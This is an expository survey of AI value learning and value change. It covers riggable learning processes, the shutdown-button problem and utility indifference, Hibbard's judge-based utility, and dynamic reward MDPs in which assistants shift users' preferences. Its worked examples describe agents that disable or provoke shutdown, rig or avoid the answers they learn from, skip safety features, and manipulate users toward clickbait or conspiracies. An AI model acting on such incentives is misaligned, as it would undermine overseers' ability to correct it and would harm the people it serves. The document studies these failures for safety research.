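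Neither weight is zero, so $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. This is impossible if the objectives have different discount factors, as work and play do.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, we multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor. Work and play both start with a weight of 1, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from that day on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

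It doesn't have to remember its whole history to do this. It only needs one extra number for each objective, which it updates at every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

Adding these numbers to the state makes the combined reward Markov again. The theorem doesn't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$, and Pitis treats the choice as an open ethical question.

The enlarged state gives the agent one consistent set of preferences, but they are the ones it started with. Pitis objects that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights gradually shift from the inherited ones towards those the current decision-maker would choose. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 controls how much influence the past has.

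He tests this on an agent whose preference shifts over ten days from constant play to playing once every ten days. With $\eta = 1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its first-day values. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. With $\eta = 0$, it plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. Setting $\eta$ to 0.9 instead of 1 therefore loses only about 3% by the agent's first-day values and still lets its later selves play.

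## Learning what to value and influencing what is learned

The agent that shifts from play to work knows in advance how its preferences will change, but the mug-making machine has to wait for its owner to say "red" or "blue". If the owner says "red", the machine may have learned that the owner wanted a red mug all along, or it may have acquired a new goal. The same fixed function $u'$ fits both descriptions, but the difference matters once the machine can influence what its owner says.

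### When the goal is a fact

Let $G$ be the utility function the machine ought to have, and suppose it depends only on what the owner wanted before the machine started running. The machine can learn about $G$ but can't alter it. If it reasons correctly, $P(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $G$ is $u$ given everything in $h$. Then for any action $a$,

$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, P(u \mid hao) = P(u \mid h)$$

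Each term on the left is the probability that the machine observes $o$ and that $G$ is $u$. Adding the terms gives the probability that $G$ is $u$, whatever the machine observes. The action doesn't change this probability because it can't alter $G$.

So the machine's expected future probability equals its present one, which makes the sequence of its probabilities a martingale. Before its owner speaks, the machine gives $u_R$ a probability of 0.55. The owner's word will move this to 0.9 or 0.2 with equal chances, and the average of those is 0.55. The machine can expect to become more certain, but not more certain of red in particular.

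It follows that the fixed function gives the machine the right incentives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_u P(u \mid h_T)\, u(h_T)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[G(h_T)\right]$$

The left side is the expected value of Dewey's average, and the right side is the machine's expected performance on the correct goal. A machine that maximises one therefore maximises the other. It has no reason to avoid free evidence, because it could always ignore what it learned. It has no reason to corrupt the evidence either, because that would only make the evidence less useful.

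### One choice under three models

Suppose an agent can make either A or B. Two goals are equally likely to be the right one. Under goal A, making A is worth 4, and under goal B, making B is worth 10. Everything else is worth 0. Before making anything, the agent can ask a person which goal is right, or it can force the person to say "B".

Suppose first that whatever the person says becomes the goal. If the agent asks, it gets 4 or 10 with equal probability, for an expected value of 7. If it forces the answer "B" and makes B, it gets 10 for certain.

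Now suppose the agent uses present valuation, so it judges everything by its present mixture of the two goals. Making A is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and making B is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent asks, it will make A half the time and B half the time, which is worth 3.5. It does better by making B without asking, so it refuses to learn.

Finally, suppose that the answer is evidence of which goal was right all along, and that the person answers honestly unless forced. Asking is worth 7, as before. But a forced answer carries no information, so the agent still thinks the goals are equally likely, and its best option is to make B, for an expected value of 5.

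| Plan | Answer sets the goal | Present mixture judges | Answer is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then act on the answer | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Force "B", then make B | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Make B without an answer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the answer sets the agent's goal, the agent would give up as much as 3 units to force the answer instead of asking for it. If the answer is evidence about the goal, the agent would give up as much as 2 units to hear an honest one. An agent that judges outcomes by its present values would give up as much as 1.5 units to avoid hearing it.

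The present valuer prefers B to A at the start and A to B after an honest "A", so no fixed function represents its preferences throughout. The other two agents each have a fixed function, and the two functions differ only in how they score histories with a forced answer. Making B after a forced "B" scores 10 if the answer sets the goal and 5 if the answer is evidence. So we can't predict whether an agent will force the answer just from knowing that it has a fixed function. We also need to know how the function scores forced answers, and a designer can't choose that score without deciding whether there was a fact to learn.

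The causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also explain this difference. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it can affect that thing and that thing affects its score. When the answer sets the goal, the agent can affect its score by influencing the answer, because the answer changes the goal and the goal changes the score. When the answer is evidence, it affects the score only through the agent's later choice of what to make, so the agent's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative.

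A designer could easily build the wrong model by accident, for example by intending the answer to be evidence but writing a rule $P$ that depends only on the word and not on how the agent obtained it. A forced "B" then counts as much as an honest one, so forcing is worth 10 again and the agent will force the answer.

### Motivated value selection

An agent can steer what it learns without using force. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that it could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, or ask a leading question.

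Armstrong's main example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each goal a probability of 0.5, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks which goal is right, it will believe the answer completely. An agent that judges everything by its present mixture of goals values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it is worth 1, while not asking is worth 1.5. The agent therefore kills three people without asking. Armstrong warns that designers can get this result from a small slip in a formula, by conditioning the weights on the agent's evidence and action so far instead of on the world it ends up in.

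Judging each outcome by the weights the agent will have there raises the value of asking to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But this repair isn't enough, because an agent that can predict the answer will be "cake" would still prefer not to ask. Asking is worth 1, for one cake, while not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent stays undecided until it hears the answer. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would want someone to confirm that cakes are good, and would sacrifice some utility to arrange it.

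An agent that treated the answer as evidence couldn't be in this position. If it knew that a reliable person would say "cake", it would already value only cakes. Armstrong turns this into a requirement, "conservation of expected ethics", that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct.

He then shows that even this requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it chooses. If it remains undecided about its values, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose someone offers to tell it that the right goal is whichever thing is harder to make. If it listened, it would make one of the harder thing, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet the probability that cakes are the right goal is 0.5 whether or not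 it listens, since cakes are as likely to be the harder thing as the easier one.

The statement changes what the agent would conclude from a further fact. Before hearing it, learning that cakes are easy would leave the probability of cakes at 0.5. Afterwards, the same fact would reduce it to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(u \mid f, a)\right] = P(u \mid f)$$

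An agent that meets this condition and judges its future actions by its future values can't gain by manipulating what it learns. Armstrong admits he doesn't know how to build one and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalize these ideas in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process as any rule $P(u \mid h_T)$ that gives the probability of each utility function $u$ after a complete history $h_T$. (They call these reward functions, but each one scores complete histories.) The agent also has beliefs about which environment $\mu$ it is in, which determines the probability of each observation.

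A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning about the environment. There must be some rule $Q(u \mid \mu)$ that says which utility functions are right in each environment, such that

$$P(u \mid h_T) = \sum_\mu Q(u \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_T)$$

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they don't appear in $Q$.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference, on average, to what it learns. For every history $h$, the expected utility function

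$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_u P(u \mid h_T)\, u \;\middle|\; h\right]$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, so it is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1. The learning rule stays the same, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

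If the child is sure that the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about what they both think and asking either parent reveals it.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives a 50% chance of "banker", but it is still influenceable. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of that goal, so $Q$ must make "banker" certain in every environment where she would say it, including this one. By the same reasoning, the father's answer requires $Q$ to make "doctor" certain in this environment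 too. No $Q$ can do both, so the child isn't learning a fact about the environment.

This gap can allow serious manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can switch the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

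Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: any unriggable process has the same expected utility function after every complete history as some uninfluenceable process with a larger set of environments. For the child with independent parents, the equivalent process uses some strange goals. In environments where both parents would say "banker", the right goal is 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's, and in environments where they would disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two functions. If the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker's function.

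The equivalence preserves the agent's best policy, so under the equivalent uninfluenceable process, the chess player's best policy is still to switch the goals and lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent is learning about some fact, but designers also have to make sure it is the fact they care about.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a loss that is certain under every utility function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's utility by 1 under either goal, and the child still knows what each parent will say. The child asks her anyway, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Yet the child would have done better to ask the father under both the banker's utility function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Any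 riggable process can lead to one if we replace its utility functions with suitable others and leave the rest of the process alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program learns by trial and error to move around a small grid. The money and the stethoscope are next to its starting point in different directions, the father is nearby, and the mother is further away. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. If the program asks nobody, it gives the two goals equal weight. They compared this program with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, using her answer as the correct standard for both.

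| What the program knows about the parents | What the ordinary program does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

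In the first row, the program walks over to hear an answer it can already predict, and in the second it avoids hearing one. The third result depends most on the choice of standard, since the program does badly only because the standard counts the mother's opinion and not the father's.

Armstrong and colleagues write each learning process as one fixed function, Hibbard's $u'$ on complete histories. They add in a footnote that we can't tell from this function whether the process is riggable. A pool containing only $u'$ gives the same function as the riggable pool it came from, but it is uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn. So "riggable" describes how someone has divided an agent's behaviour into learning a goal and pursuing it. A designer who intends the agent to learn something needs that division, because without it they can't say that the child who picks a convenient parent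 has done anything wrong.

### Asking what would have happened

The comparison program shows one way to repair a riggable process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with three instructions to an agent. If the instruction is "Pursue the goal that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago", the agent can't influence the goal. If it is "Pursue the goal that will be in this envelope in an hour", the agent can write the goal itself. If it is "Pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if we hadn't turned you on", the agent again can't influence the goal. It can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

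Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply this idea to a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Later it sells drinks, and it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it gives to someone without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification or if a human check finds a wristband mistake. Humans check only 1% of people, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

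The solution is to reward a sale according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't help if people want real control over the agent while it is running, because an agent that follows what people would have said in other circumstances need not respond to what they say now. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify during operation to be riggable. An off switch raises the same difficulty.

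### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent that takes an action $a_1$, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is by cases:

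$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody pressed the button} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if someone did} \end{cases}$$

This is the construction $U(h) = u(h;h)$ again. The button press changes the agent's values, but the history records the press, so the agent has a single fixed utility function over histories. The agent will shut down on command, but its behavior before the command is a problem.

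Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down on command is worth $c$, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent could disable the button, or it could alarm the programmers and raise the chance of a press to 90%. Either action would reduce the value of normal operation to 9.

| First action | Expected utility | $c = 0$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
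| Leave the button alone | $5 + 0.5c$ | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Disable the button | $9$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm the programmers | $0.9 + 0.9c$ | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If $c$ is below 8, the agent disables the button. If $c$ is above 10.25, it alarms the programmers, and Soares and colleagues worry that it might do so by deliberately causing harm. The agent leaves the button alone only when $c$ is between these values, and this range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation gets easier. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results are ordinary consequences of maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown.

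Not everyone thinks both incentives are equally bad. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging its own shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes agents whose goal is to shut down. It argues that an agent that learned to escape human control would use this ability to switch itself off, and that the danger of manipulation is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

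An agent could instead treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence that it is doing something wrong. The Off-Switch Game shows that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this assumes the agent is already trying to do what the person wants, which is itself a hard problem. Soares and colleagues give an example of how this could go wrong, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent may be uncertain which drugs satisfy people most and try to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because its learning rule doesn't allow for the possibility that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

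### Paying the agent to be indifferent

If the agent cares about the button because one case is worth more than the other, we could adjust the payments until they are equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed this method, and Soares and colleagues analyse a version of it. When someone presses the button, the agent gets $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1\right]$$

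The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For any $a_1$, the agent's expected utility is now $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ with or without a press, so it won't give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down on command, because $f$ doesn't depend on $a_2$ and so can't affect the choice of a second action.

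Soares and colleagues prove that, before it learns whether the button has been pressed, this agent acts exactly like one that maximises $U_N$ and is certain that nobody will press the button. It therefore plans like a naive agent, as if its values will not change, even though its beliefs about the button may be accurate.

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong extends the method to any change from a utility function $u$ to another function $v$. At the change, the agent loses the utility it expects from $v$ and gains what it would have expected from keeping $u$. Suppose it can gain 5 units of $u$ today or 6 next week, but its values will change tomorrow. It waits, and by next week it no longer cares about $u$, so it gets neither. Armstrong proves that the agent must behave this way, because an agent that prepared for the change wouldn't be indifferent to it.

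The version studied by Soares and colleagues has a stranger fault, in that the agent can act as though arranging to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it learns the result at the same time as whether the button has been pressed. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation for a press matches this, so a press is also worth 10, and the agent builds the arm.

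Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove this incentive. In Armstrong's original proposal, the agent is indifferent to a random event, such as whether the button's signal gets through a wire, rather than to the press itself. Shutting down after tails would then be worth 0, the same as continuing after tails, so the arm would gain nothing. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as the random event. If the agent could work out the result in advance, the formula for its compensation might require dividing zero by zero.

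### A utility that depends on beliefs

The added term $f$ is an average over what the agent expects, so it can differ between two agents with the same history. Suppose one agent thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it has an 80% chance of landing heads. Both watch the coin, someone presses the button for unrelated reasons, and both shut down. Shutting down is worth 0 under $U_S$, so with $f$ added, the first agent scores 5 and the second scores 8. Their actions and observations are identical, so no function of the history alone can give both scores.

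We could build one set of probabilities into the utility function, as Soares and colleagues do when they write $U$ as a function of $a_1$, $o$ and $a_2$. But the resulting function works only for an agent with those beliefs. If we give the function for a fair coin to the agent that expects heads 80% of the time, that agent values continuing at 8 and shutdown at 5, so it has a reason to protect itself from the button. The function that rationalised Erik's choice to take an umbrella had the same fault.

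Designers can't avoid this by using the true probabilities either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the calculation has to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. Soares and colleagues add that the designers may not know what the agent will expect when they build it, and that its expectations may change enormously later, for example if it wins a lottery.

When the payment is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a payment equal to what the agent would expect to get once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. If the agent expects 5 at that point but could get 6 by a route that avoids the button, it takes that route.

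An agent that keeps learning must therefore recalculate its compensation, so the choice of standpoint arises again. Suppose continuing is worth 5 today, and tomorrow's news will change this to 8 or 2. The agent will then adjust the compensation to match, so it will be indifferent to the button either way. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article explaining these proposals, describes two ways for the agent to think about this today.

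The agent can use present valuation, which means judging tomorrow by today's payment of 5. Today's agent would then want tomorrow's agent to prevent a press after good news, because 8 is more than 5, and to cause one after bad news. Tomorrow's agent won't want to do either, so today's agent has a reason to bind it. This makes the agent dynamically inconsistent.

Alternatively, the agent can judge each future by the payment it will calculate there. This makes it consistent, and if we hold its probabilities fixed, one function on histories can describe it. But the agent then has no incentive to shut down well, because the payment makes up for any loss. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. It could include a feature that stops the machines safely when someone presses the button, or leave the feature out to save a little time. Suppose leaving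 it out raises $U_N$ by 1 unit but lowers $U_S$ by 1,000 units if someone presses the button. The payment $f$ then rises by 1,001, so the agent expects to be 1 unit better off even after a press, and it leaves the safety feature out.

Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two of their requirements. They wanted the agent to maximise $U_N$ until someone presses the button, but a true maximiser of $U_N$ puts no resources into preparing for a shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to satisfy most of the original requirements with a different construction, but that construction also needs an extension to make the agent pass on its willingness to shut down to any agents it creates.

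## Serving people whose values change

An AI that serves people may have to deal with changes in their values as well as its own. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order her fast food. Its job is still to serve Alice, but it has to decide whether to follow her earlier wishes or her current ones.

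The problem is harder if the assistant can influence what people want. Suppose a reader values an evening with a book at 6 and an evening of videos at 4. His assistant could fill his screen with clips for a month, after which he would value videos at 10 and books at 1. For simplicity, suppose the month of clips has no downside in itself and he follows whatever the assistant recommends.

| What the assistant does | By his present values | By his values at the end |
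|---|---|---|
| Recommends a book | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends videos | 4 | 4 |
| Nudges him, then recommends a book | 6 | 1 |
| Nudges him, then recommends videos | 4 | 10 |

Under present valuation, the assistant recommends a book. It is indifferent to nudging him first, but only because he follows its recommendations. If he chose for himself, he would pick videos after the nudging. That choice is worth 4 by his present values, so an assistant that foresaw it would not nudge him. Under hindsight valuation, the assistant nudges him and recommends videos.

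The hindsight result holds only if his old and new numbers are on the same scale. If the nudging just makes him use bigger numbers, so that his new 10 is worth 5 on his old scale, the assistant should leave him with his books.

### Three histories

Hibbard's utility function for human values keeps the people who judge separate from the future they judge. It has three arguments:

$$u(h_m, h_x, h')$$

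The AI learns its model of the world from the history $h_m$. It uses this model to predict how people, as they are at the end of $h_x$, would judge a possible future $h'$. A change in $h_m$ can alter the score even if the judges stay the same, because a better model predicts their judgments more accurately.

To calculate the score, the AI simulates society at the end of $h_x$ and at the end of $h'$. Each simulated person from the end of $h_x$ explores the society at the end of $h'$ by sight and sound, then rates it between 0 and 1. The AI combines these ratings into an average that gives extra weight to improving the lowest ones.

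The AI's incentives depend on how the designer sets $h_x$. In Hibbard's first version, $h_x$ is the same as $h'$, so future people rate their own lives. This gives the AI a motive to alter those people. His example is an AI that performs brain surgery on a man so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him.

If present people are the judges, the AI gains nothing from the surgery, because the man as he is now rates his life after the operation. Hibbard also counts only people who already exist, since otherwise the AI could raise the average rating by creating people who are easy to please. He counts a dead judge's rating as 0, because leaving the dead out of the average would give the AI a reason to kill people who give low ratings.

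But if the same judges stay in place forever, their values do too. Hibbard asks whether we would want "human prejudices of past centuries" to run our world today. He expects people's values to change because people will become richer, better educated and more intelligent. He therefore has the AI periodically replace $h_x$ with the current history, perhaps at every step. He also suggests letting the existing judges decide by consensus who else should count as human, so that new kinds of beings could have a say.

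### Why the AI may want to remove the reset

The AI uses present valuation between resets. Suppose the reader's friends, rather than his assistant, are about to turn him into a video fan. After its next reset, the assistant will recommend videos, which are worth 4 by his present values. Without the reset, it would keep recommending books, which are worth 6. If it foresees this, it would give up to 2 units per evening to disable the reset. It would gain just as much by keeping him away from his friends.

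Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's definition, which includes the reset, and its utility function, which gives the agent a reason to remove the reset. He points out that, more generally, an agent that maximises utility subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

Hibbard's solution is an agent that learns from its own record to predict the value of its actions. For each past action, it calculates how people, as they were just before it, would rate everything that followed. The raters change from one action to the next, so the scores the agent learns to predict already include the resets. Hibbard argues that this removes the conflict, although he doesn't prove that the agent will always keep to its designers' intentions.

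However, he also thinks that letting the judges change restores the agent's motive to alter them, so he adds a filter. For the events that followed an action, the agent compares how people rated them before the action with how people at later times rate them. If the later ratings are higher, the action gets a value of 0. The strictest version of the filter allows no increase at any later time. One looser version allows no increase on average, and another allows no upward trend.

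The filter stops the assistant from nudging the reader towards videos, because his rating of the same evenings rises from 4 to 10. But it would also give 0 to music lessons that teach a child to enjoy concerts she used to find boring, because it checks only whether ratings went up, not how they did. This is awkward for Hibbard, who expects a good AI to educate people and welcomes the effect on their values. The filter also does nothing about changes that make people harder to please.

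### What disappears when the judges lose their own slot

Hibbard shows that a similar design can have a utility function with only one argument:

$$u(h_t) = \begin{cases} u(h_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, h_t) & \text{if every action passes the filter} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The people who exist one step earlier judge each step, and $h_t$ determines who they are. This is nearly the construction $U(h) = u(h;h)$, except that the judges are one step behind. Since the function is fixed, the proof that an ideal agent won't choose to modify itself applies to an agent that uses this function.

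The construction removes the argument that specifies who judges a future. With three arguments, we can hold a future fixed and change who judges it, so an evening of videos after the nudging can be worth 4 to the reader as he was and 10 to the reader as he is now. The one-argument function assigns a single number to that evening. If the number is 0, we can't tell whether people disliked the evening or the assistant manipulated them into liking it.

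The filter relies on comparing the two sets of judges, so Hibbard needs the separate slot to work out the fixed function, even though the finished function doesn't have one.

The one-argument function also does not reproduce the original design, in which the AI plans with today's judges and switches to new ones at each reset. For the nudged reader, that AI ranks books above videos before the reset and below them afterwards. This reversal violates the affine condition, so no fixed function represents the AI's preferences both before and after the reset.

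### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll and colleagues build the person's changing values into the description of the problem. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, and $A$ is the set of actions the AI can take. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the reward that the person assigns to a step when they are in state $\theta$, even if the step happens when they are in a different state.

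Carroll and colleagues think of $R_\theta$ as whatever the best available method would learn from someone in state $\theta$. It may reflect the effects of hunger or bias, so it need not match the person's true values.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob assigns 10 to each step when the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step when it shows him conspiracy theories. As a believer, he assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown conspiracy theories, so the best policy by one of his reward functions is the opposite of the best policy by the other.

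Carroll and colleagues define an AI's policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states the person goes through, compared with an AI that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several small examples besides Bob's. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant pushes him, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. In another, users of a news service enjoy clickbait at first but then become disillusioned and enjoy everything less.

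The table shows what an optimal AI does under each objective, if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Bob | Derek | News users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's values at each step | Shows conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | By their values at the end | Shows conspiracies | Pushes him until the last step | News |
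| Initial | By their values at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | By the values they would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI may not influence them | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | As real-time, but looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
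| Privileged | By one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values they could have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The real-time objective is running valuation without a discount. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracies earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 30. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so an AI with a two-step horizon leaves him alone.

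Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic cases with two reward functions, where the person cannot change back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it can without it, then causing the change scores higher under the real-time objective than avoiding it, provided the horizon is long enough.

An AI can influence a person's values even if the person never wants it to. In another of their examples, a person assigns 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, the person assigns 25 and 20 instead. Both reward functions favour leaving the person alone, but the AI influences them anyway because both rewards are higher afterwards.

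The final objective, hindsight valuation, can reward influence even over a single step. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories once, he becomes a believer and scores that step at 100, compared with 10 if the AI leaves him alone.

The initial objective applies the person's first values throughout. It can give the AI a reason to influence people, even though their later values don't count. Derek's first values favour being a poet, for example, so the AI pushes him into a life he then rates at −10 per step. This objective can also lock people in. If Bob is a believer when the AI starts, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers anyway, it will turn him back.

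Carroll and colleagues illustrate a subtler form of lock-in with a robot that helps someone play a cooking game. Players come to enjoy whichever tasks they do, and this player initially likes only delivering plates. The robot blocks her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would improve her score, because she might start to like the task.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because a system that plans only one step ahead recommends clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives the system an incentive to influence people in ways that take longer to increase its reward.

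Carroll and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training often relies on people comparing finished responses, which is closer to the final objective. A response may then score well because it flatters the raters or hides information from them.

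### Which objectives reduce to one fixed reward

An objective that is a utility function over whole courses of events reduces to an ordinary fixed reward, but how much the state must include varies. For the real-time objective, we only need to add the person's current cognitive state to the state of the world:

$$R(s,\theta,a,s') = R_\theta(s,a,s')$$

This reward function is fixed, although the person's values change. The myopic objective uses the same function with a discount factor of 0. The privileged objective doesn't need the cognitive state. The initial objective needs a record of the person's first cognitive state if that can vary. The natural-shifts objective needs the time step, once someone has worked out how the person's values would probably have developed without the AI.

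The final objective can't be computed from the person's current cognitive state alone, because it also scores earlier steps by the person's final values. One solution is to keep a running total of the score under each set of values the person might end up with, and give the matching total as the reward at the end.

However, the constrained and ParetoUD objectives do not fit this pattern. ParetoUD first requires a policy $\pi$ to be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could have. If $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward by $R_\theta$, this means

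$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

It then excludes any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher under at least one reward function and no lower under the others.

Suppose plan A is worth 10 by one of a person's reward functions and 0 by the other, plan B is the reverse, and inaction is worth 4 by both. Neither plan passes, because each is worth less than inaction by one of the functions. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them does pass, because the toss is worth 5 by both. No fixed reward function can make the toss optimal without making A and B optimal too, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of theirs.

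The constraint on influence raises the same difficulty. If someone has a 50% chance of becoming a vegetarian without the AI, the constraint allows the AI to toss a coin to decide whether to make them one, but not to always make them one or always prevent it. Any fixed reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes both forbidden policies optimal.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the most natural way to include changing values in the state produces the real-time objective. A designer who does this for convenience may therefore end up rewarding the AI for influencing people.

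### Respecting later values without manufacturing them

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same rewards and transition probabilities as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on the rewards and transition probabilities can support both judgments. Even Diana's case isn't obvious, since she may have a good reason not to want to be bothered.

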